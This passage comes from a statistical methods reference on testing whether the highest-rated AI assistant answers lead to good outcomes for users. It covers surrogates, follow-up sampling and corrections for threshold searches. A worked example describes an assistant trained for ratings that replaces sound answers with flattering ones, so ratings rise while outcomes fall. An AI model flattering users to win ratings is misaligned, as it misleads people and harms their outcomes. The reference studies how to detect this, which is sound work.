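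*Worst-case bounds* do not require the assumption. The lower bound counts everyone who did not answer as having done badly, and the upper bound counts them all as having done well. The share who did well is then between 21% and 82% in the top decile and between 24% and 84% in the rest, so the true difference could be anywhere from −63 to +58 percentage points. Even if answering were unrelated to outcomes, the bounds would show that the top decile does better only if more than 91% of people in both groups answered.

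Bounds on a low percentile are wider still. If 40% of people answer, the missing 60% could include all the worst outcomes, so the 5th percentile could be as low as the scale allows. It can't be higher than the 12.5th percentile of the answers, because 5% of everyone is the same number of people as 12.5% of those who answered.

It is often more useful to calculate how different the missing people would have to be to change the conclusion. In the example, 54% of the top-decile users who answered did well. If 64% of those who did not answer also did well, the reversal would disappear, provided the other group's answers are representative. A difference of 10 percentage points is plausible, so the survey is weak evidence of a reversal.

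### How long to wait

Waiting longer to measure an outcome captures more of an answer's consequences, but also more unrelated events. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities know about this trade-off. According to these experts, a change in how a social media platform ranks content takes about a month to produce half of its long-term effect on daily use.

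Suppose that consequences of AI advice emerge at a similar speed, with half of the effect present after four weeks and half of the remainder after another four. Let the long-term slope be 0.5, as in dataset A, and let unrelated events add 0.1 to the outcome's variance each week. The number of top-decile conversations needed to detect the slope with 80% power is then:

| Weeks of waiting | Share of the effect present | Variance of the scatter | Top-decile conversations |
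|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.85 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 50% | 1.15 | 850 |
| 12 | 88% | 1.95 | 470 |
| 26 | 99% | 3.35 | 640 |
| 52 | 100% | 5.95 | 1,100 |

In this example, the best time to measure is at about 12 weeks. It would be earlier if the effect emerged faster or unrelated events added more noise. Drop-out also tends to grow with time, which is another reason to measure earlier.

Later events that depend on the answer can bias the outcome as well as add noise. Li and colleagues point out that a later intervention can correct an earlier mistake. For example, someone who receives bad medical advice may see a doctor before the follow-up, and the outcome will then look better than the advice alone would have made it.

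An early measurement can also have the wrong sign. Most of Sigerson and colleagues' participants considered such reversals rare. They cite 200 Netflix experiments in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months 95% of the time. But reversals were more common when a platform changed the quality of its content. Facebook, for example, reduced the weight of quality signals such as clickbait detection for a random group of users. After one month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube showed fewer "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months.

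Training an assistant for high ratings also changes the quality of its content, so the exceptions may be more relevant than the rule. The evidence is limited because the outcomes measure use, not well-being. Companies also run long experiments on only a few selected changes, and Sigerson and colleagues say systematic public evidence is scarce.

### Predicting long-term outcomes from short-term ones

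A developer who can't wait a year may try to predict the long-term outcome from early measurements. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several such measurements, called *surrogates*, into one prediction. The method needs historical data with both surrogates and long-term outcomes, and a new experiment with surrogates only:

1. In the historical data, estimate the average long-term outcome for each combination of surrogates and background characteristics.
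2. Use this relation to predict the long-term outcome of everyone in the new experiment.
3. Compare the average prediction between the experiment's groups.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. They predicted the effect in Riverside from employment, earnings and welfare records, using data from three other sites as the historical data. With six quarters of records, their estimate was close to the effect on average employment over nine years, and its standard errors were 35% smaller than those from the actual long-term outcomes.

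The standard errors are smaller because the prediction leaves out the variation in outcomes that the surrogates don't explain. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) also found narrower intervals for this reason. The extra precision is real only if the method's assumptions hold, and the interval does not account for the risk that they fail.

Apart from random assignment, or an adequate adjustment for how people came to be in each group, the method needs two assumptions:

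- *Surrogacy* means that among people with the same surrogates and background, the group they were in says nothing more about their long-term outcome.
- *Comparability* means that the relation between surrogates and long-term outcomes is the same in the historical data and the new experiment. The historical data must also cover all the surrogate values that occur in the experiment.

Athey and colleagues prove that the two datasets alone cannot test these assumptions, because neither contains both the experimental groups and the long-term outcome.

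Surrogacy fails if a change affects the outcome in a way the surrogates miss. In tests built on advertising data, *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) found that the relative bias grew with the size of the missed effect. Unobserved causes can also distort the results. For example, people with more free time may use a service more now and stay with it longer, which makes early use look more valuable than it is. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) notes that a change can then raise early engagement but lower long-term retention, even if the surrogates capture every path from the change to the outcome. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) criticizes the comparability assumption because it requires one common relation in data that may vary greatly.

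### Why surrogates may fail among the highest ratings

If the rating is the only surrogate, the prediction is the outcome-by-rating curve from old conversations. This prediction can fail, as Athey and colleagues' example of online advertising shows. People who click on an informative advertisement are often interested in the product, so clicks predict purchases. If a company then switches to clickbait, clicks increase but purchases do not.

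Suppose an assistant's old answers rated four had an average outcome of 0.5. Of those rated five, 90% were sound, with an outcome of +1, and 10% were merely flattering, with an outcome of −1, so the average for fives was 0.8. Training for ratings then replaces fours with flattering fives in a fifth of all conversations. The old curve of average outcome by rating predicts that the overall average will rise by 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.06, but it falls by 0.2 × (0.5 + 1) = 0.30.

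A second surrogate improves the prediction. Suppose the developer also asks after a week whether the advice worked, and the answer is yes for 90% of sound fives and 30% of flattering ones. With both surrogates, the developer would predict an average outcome of 0.37 for the new fives and an overall fall of 0.03. The direction is now right, but the predicted fall is only about a tenth of the real one, because even the old fives that "did not work" after a week were mostly sound.

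This failure is most likely at the highest ratings, because training changes why answers receive them. Sigerson and colleagues describe a similar problem, which one participant called "metric gaming". Use on day 7 may have predicted use on day 60 in past experiments, but a company that sends a notification every seven days can raise day-7 use without any lasting effect. Very high ratings may also be so rare in the old data that the developer has to extrapolate the curve.

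Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating a surrogate requires at least some long experiments. They prefer surrogates learned from past experiments to those learned from ordinary logs. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at the music service Pandora, estimates from observational methods were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

Learning from past experiments can be distorted in much the same way as when people report both the rating and the outcome. If one group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, both its short-term and long-term results look good. Regressing long-term effects on short-term ones across many small experiments can therefore show a strong relation even when none of the tested changes had any effect. One remedy is to randomly split each experiment's users into two halves and take the short-term effect from one half and the long-term effect from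 the other, so that the same chance differences don't affect both.

Companies also tend to stop experiments early when the results are extreme, so the experiments that run for a long time contain few large effects and few harmful changes. A developer who optimizes strongly for ratings may produce much larger short-term gains than any of these long experiments did, and would then have little evidence about the long-term outcomes that usually follow such gains.

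## Designing a study that combines the tools

Ratings cost little, but each later outcome requires a follow-up and weeks of waiting, so researchers can usually collect outcomes for only some of the rated conversations. *Two-phase sampling* uses the ratings to choose which ones. In phase 1, researchers collect a rating for every conversation. In phase 2, they collect outcomes for a random sample in which conversations at some rating levels are more likely to be selected than others.

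### Following up more of the highest-rated conversations

Suppose researchers have 10,000 rated conversations and can afford 2,000 follow-ups. If they choose at random, about 200 of the outcomes come from the top decile. They could instead follow up all 1,000 top-decile conversations and a random 1,000 of the other 9,000. In dataset B the standard errors would be about these:

| Estimate in dataset B | Random follow-up | Whole top decile plus 1 in 9 of the rest |
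|---|---|---|
| Slope in the top decile | 0.15 | 0.065 |
| Average outcome under best-of-100 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Average outcome under best-of-10 | 0.044 | 0.028 |
| Slope below the top decile | 0.024 | 0.032 |
| Average outcome of all conversations | 0.022 | 0.028 |

The top-decile slope in B is −0.4. Random follow-up would detect this decline a little less than 80% of the time, while following up the whole top decile would almost always detect it. But following up the whole top decile makes other estimates less precise. The standard error of the slope across the rest of the scale is a third larger, and the overall average is only as precise as one from about 1,250 random follow-ups.

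Half of this sample comes from the top decile, so unweighted estimates for the full set of conversations are wrong. The unweighted correlation would be 0.56 in dataset A and 0.45 in B, although the true correlation is 0.5 in both. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this, as it does for drop-out, by giving each conversation in the top decile a weight of 1 and every other conversation a weight of 9. Yang, Shepherd and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal two-phase sampling designs for generalized raking estimators*, note that such weights give unbiased totals as long as every case had some chance of selection.

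The slope within the top decile needs no weights, because every case there has the same weight. The best-of-n curve needs them, and so does λ(p), because its cut-off for the best 10% of outcomes depends on everyone's outcomes. Statistics based on pairs, such as how often the better-rated of two conversations had the better outcome, are also biased if the analyst ignores unequal sampling, as *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) points out. A pair's weight is the product of the two conversations' weights, so it is 81 when both come from below the top decile.

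### The best allocation depends on the question

Yang and colleagues build on Neyman allocation, a 1934 rule for estimating an average by sampling each group in proportion to its size times the standard deviation within it. In B this rule assigns only about 180 of the 2,000 follow-ups to the top decile, fewer than random sampling would. The best split for comparing the slope above the 90th percentile with the slope below it would put about 1,340 follow-ups in the top decile. Only 1,000 conversations are available there, so the best available design follows up all of them.

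Tuning a sample to one question makes estimates for another less precise. Yang and colleagues simulated studies that followed up 1,000 of 10,000 cases in four waves, using the results of each wave to plan the next. In one setting, tuning the last two waves to one regression coefficient instead of another lowered the first coefficient's variance by 13% but raised the second's by 23%. Planning those waves to minimize the sum of the two variances came close to the best result for both.

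Several waves are harder to run when outcomes take months to appear. With a 12-week wait, four waves take almost a year. Two waves are more practical, with a small first wave to measure how much outcomes vary and how many people respond.

Ratings can also make the weighted estimates more precise. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) gives a formula for studies with a cheap measure of all N cases and a costly measure of a random share π. If the two measures have correlation ρ, the costly measurements are worth n* ordinary ones, where

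1/n* = (1/N) × (1 + (1 − ρ²)(1 − π)/π)

With 10,000 ratings, 2,000 random follow-ups and a correlation of 0.5, n* is 2,500. The gain is modest because ratings explain only a quarter of the variance in outcomes.

Kim also shows that unequal sampling can reduce the number of costly measurements from 195 to 94. That comparison overstates the benefit, because the design with 195 oversamples the wrong group. Sampling both groups equally would take about 101 by Kim's formula. Unequal sampling saves little when the goal is an overall average, but it helps much more with the top-decile slope, because only top-decile outcomes carry information about that slope.

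*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) presents a method that directs follow-ups towards cases whose outcomes a model predicts with little confidence, while still producing valid confidence intervals. A developer could use it below the top decile, for example to follow up more conversations on topics where outcomes vary widely.

Following up conversations from every level of the rating scale can reduce error almost as much as following up only the highest and lowest ratings. *Sampling Strategies for Internal Validation Samples for Exposure Measurement–Error Correction* reports a simulation based on body-fat measurements in which 10% of cases had the accurate measurement. Compared with random sampling, sampling the extremes reduced the mean squared error by 41%, and sampling from every level of the less accurate measure reduced it by 36%. Kong, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Subdata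 Selection for Measurement-Constrained Linear Regression under Model Misspecification*, note that most selection methods, including one that picks extremes, assume the fitted model is correct. A study of tail divergence can't assume that the relationship is a straight line. Without outcomes from the middle of the scale, researchers couldn't see where the curve bends, and no weight could represent conversations that had no chance of selection.

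### What to fix before seeing the outcomes

Researchers should write down four choices before they look at any outcomes:

- The threshold at which the top group begins. They may use the ratings to choose it, for example to check that the scale separates the top decile from the rest, but not the outcomes.
- The outcome window, such as 12 weeks. Someone who measures outcomes after 4, 12 and 26 weeks and reports the most striking result has run three tests.
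- The smallest decline that matters. With a standard error of 0.065, a study has 80% power to detect a slope of −0.18, which would lower the average outcome by about 0.16 standard deviations between the top 10% and the top 1%. As in a randomized trial, a claim that outcomes do not fall requires a confidence interval that excludes this decline.
- The number of looks at the data. Five evenly spaced looks, each with a test at the 5% level, give a false alarm in about 14% of studies. Testing at 1.6% each time keeps the total at 5%.

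Researchers should also specify the model and how they will interpret it. Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, re-examined a study reporting that workers were most creative with moderate use of AI. The workers described their use of AI, and a week later their supervisors rated their creativity. The preregistration specified a quadratic curve but not which covariates to include or how to interpret the result. The quadratic term was significant with covariates but not without them (p = 0.14).

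The curve turned down at high use because of data from the 38% of workers who used AI least. Among them, creativity rose steeply with AI use, and a parabola that fits a steep rise followed by a flatter stretch must eventually turn down. The downturn disappeared when Simonsohn removed those workers from the data.

Simonsohn recommends the test he introduced in *Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017). It fits separate lines to low and high values and detects a reversal only if the slopes have opposite signs and are both significant. For the study of AI use, the test gave p = 0.81. Its standard errors must allow the scatter to differ between low and high values, because in one example with uneven scatter, ordinary standard errors led to false reversals about 20% of the time.

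The two lines must also be fitted without forcing them to meet. The bent-line model used earlier in this reference makes them meet at the 90th percentile, which can bias the slope in the top decile. Suppose the average outcome rises with slope 1 up to the median rating and is flat above it. Even with unlimited data, the bent-line model gives a slope of −0.53 in the top decile, where the true slope is zero. The lower line has to fit both the rise and part of the flat stretch, so it is too high at the 90th percentile, and the upper line has to slope down from there to fit the flat outcomes.

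A separate line fitted within the top decile gives the correct slope of zero, so it should be the main test for a fall. In B, though, it needs about twice as many conversations as the bent line. The bent line is reasonable only if the curve below the threshold is close to straight.

### Searching for the threshold produces false bends

If researchers try many thresholds and keep the one that fits best, they will often find a bend that is due to chance. Vanhove (2014), in *Calibrating p-values in ‘flexible’ piecewise regression models*, simulated 10,000 datasets in which language proficiency had no real bend when plotted against the age people began learning. He tried every threshold from age 5 to 19 and kept the best-fitting one. The test was significant at the 5% level in 1,350 datasets (13.5%).

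The error rate depends on how the search is done. *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints* (Altman, 1998) discusses cancer studies that split patients into two groups at every possible value of a tumour marker and report the split with the smallest p-value. This gives false positives about 40% of the time, and a reported p-value of 0.002 corresponds to a corrected one of about 0.05. *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma* is a recent example. The best split in one group of patients gave p = 0.0041, which rose to 0.094 after correction, and the best split in another dataset showed an effect in the opposite direction.

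Hansen (2015), in *Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold*, corrects for the search by repeating it on artificial data without a bend:

1. Fit a straight line to the real data and keep the residuals.
2. Multiply each residual by a random draw from a standard normal distribution. The results serve as artificial outcomes.
3. Search these outcomes for the best-fitting bend and record how much it improves on a straight line.
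4. Repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets in which the improvement is at least as large as in the real data.

Hansen applied the method to 218 years of economic growth and government debt in the United States. Growth appeared to decline once debt passed 44% of national income. The test statistic of 5.66 would have given a p-value of about 0.02 if the threshold had been fixed in advance, but the p-value was 0.15 after correction for the threshold search. *Estimation and Inference for Multi-Kink Quantile Regression* (2020) describes a similar test for bends in percentiles.

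Researchers can also search for the threshold in one half of the data and test it in the other. In the plan with 1,000 top-decile outcomes, this raises the standard error of the slope from 0.065 to about 0.09 if the chosen threshold is near the 90th percentile. The study would still detect B's reversal almost every time, but the smallest slope it can detect with 80% power goes from −0.18 to −0.26. All of a user's conversations must go into the same half, or the two halves won't be independent.

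Running all four analyses also raises the chance of a false positive. The simplest solution is to name one main test in advance, such as the top-decile slope, and use the others to explain its result. If every test counts equally, the analyst can use the two-step correction illustrated in *False Discovery Rates in PET and CT Studies with Texture Features*. The first step is to correct any p-value that came from a search over thresholds, and the second is to apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which compares the k-th smallest of m p-values with 5% × k/m. With four tests, the limits are 1.25%, 2.5%, 3.75% and 5%. The largest p-value within its limit counts as significant, as do all smaller ones.

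### Several conversations from the same user

All the sample sizes so far assume that each conversation provides independent information. Conversations from the same user often don't, as with the heart reactions at Meta. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, addresses the same problem in tests of language models, where several questions may concern one passage of text. He calculates a clustered standard error for an average:

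clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here n is the number of scores, s̄ is their average, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different scores from the same group. If scores within a group tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the variance grows. On one reading test, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the data were about a ninth as informative as they seemed. On another test, the clustered standard error was 1.10 times the ordinary one.

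Having several conversations per user increases the variance of a slope only if both the ratings and the scatter of the outcomes are similar within users. If each user contributes m conversations, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1) × ρ_R × ρ_e, where ρ_R is the correlation between ratings from the same user and ρ_e is the corresponding correlation for the scatter. Suppose the 1,000 top-decile conversations come from 250 users with four each, and both correlations are 0.3. The standard error of the slope then rises from 0.065 to 0.073. The standard error of the average outcome grows more, by 38%, because the factor for an average includes ρ_e but not ρ_R.

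Researchers can limit the problem by following up at most one or two conversations per user, which also gives each person fewer surveys to answer. The cap changes each conversation's chance of selection, so the weights must account for it. For percentiles and tail dependence, a bootstrap should resample whole users instead of single conversations. Like the ordinary bootstrap, this version can't handle extreme percentiles or the limit of λ(p).

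### Matching results to explanations

The four tools together can rule out explanations that a single tool can't. The table shows the typical pattern for each explanation. The drop-out row assumes that people who did well after a top-rated conversation are less likely to answer.

| Explanation | Top-decile slope | 5th percentile of outcomes in the top decile | Tail dependence | Outcome curve as selection gets stronger |
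|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady benefit | Positive | Rises | λ(p) falls slowly, as in A | Keeps rising |
| Plateau | About zero | Flat | λ(p) falls faster than in A | Levels off |
| Reversal | Negative | Falls about as fast as the average | λ(p) falls to chance level | Peaks, then falls |
| Growing risk of bad outcomes | Positive | Falls | High ratings coincide more often with the worst outcomes | Average rises, but so does the share with severe harm |
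| Careless raters | Negative | Falls much faster than the average | λ(p) is near or above A's at 10% and well below it at 1% | Peaks, then falls |
| Selective drop-out | Too low, possibly negative | Too low, possibly falling | Too few of the best outcomes | May level off or fall |

These patterns describe simple cases. Dataset C also has a reversal, but its λ(p) stays at 0.30 because a minority of top-rated conversations turn out extremely well. Plotting the individual outcomes in the top decile would show the two groups.

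A reversal, careless raters and selective drop-out can look much the same, and a larger sample of the same kind won't distinguish them. A second, independent rating of the top-decile conversations can identify careless raters, as in dataset D, where the second rating falls along with the outcome.

To check for drop-out, researchers can take a random sample of the people who did not answer and try much harder to reach them. In the earlier example, 80% of the top-decile users who did not answer had done well. By reaching a random 50 of these 610 users, researchers could estimate that share with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. They could then average the results for users who did and did not answer, weighted by group size, to estimate the correct overall figure of 70% with a standard error of under 4 points. If they can't reach all 50, some of the drop-out problem remains.

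Other pairs of explanations need different measurements:

- A plateau can also come from noisy ratings or a scale with too few points. Second ratings on a finer scale would show whether the curve still levels off.
- A growing risk of bad outcomes looks like outcome error that increases with the rating. Measuring the outcome twice in the same people separates them.
- A steady benefit can reflect people's wish to justify their own ratings. Records such as product returns avoid this.
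- Any of the patterns can arise because different requests get different ratings. Randomly assigning users to weaker or stronger selection removes this explanation.

### How many outcomes each tool needs

The next table collects the sample sizes from the earlier sections, for 80% power at the 5% level. The random follow-up column gives the total number of outcomes, a tenth of which come from the top decile.

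| Tool | Question | Outcomes with random follow-up | Outcomes from the top decile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-decile correlation | Does B differ from a straight line? | 460 | 46 |
| Top-decile correlation | Does the average outcome fall in B? | 2,150 | 215 |
| Quantile regression within the top decile | Does the 5th percentile fall in B? | 9,600 | 960 |
| λ(10%) | Does B differ from A? | 1,400 | 140 |
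| λ(1%) | Does C differ from A? | 3,500 | 350 |
| Outcome curve from logged ratings | Is best-of-100 worse than best-of-10 in B? | 3,000 | 300 |
| Randomized experiment | Is best-of-100 worse than best-of-10 in B? | 350 people | Does not apply |

Following up the whole top decile of 10,000 conversations gives enough top-decile outcomes for every row. Following up 2,000 conversations at random gives enough for only two of the six questions that use existing ratings. The figures for λ(p) and the outcome curve are slightly optimistic for the two-phase plan, because both also depend on conversations below the top decile, which are sampled more thinly. The 5th percentile has almost no margin, and with 1,000 outcomes it is also in the range where Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val recommend their extremal intervals.

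Drop-out increases these numbers. If only 40% of people answer, getting 1,000 top-decile outcomes takes 2,500 top-decile conversations, which means rating 25,000. Noisy ratings can be a bigger problem than drop-out. At a reliability of 0.5, the top-decile correlation in B is about zero, so even a very large number of extra follow-ups would probably not show that outcomes fall. Researchers with ratings that noisy should spend part of the follow-up budget on second ratings.
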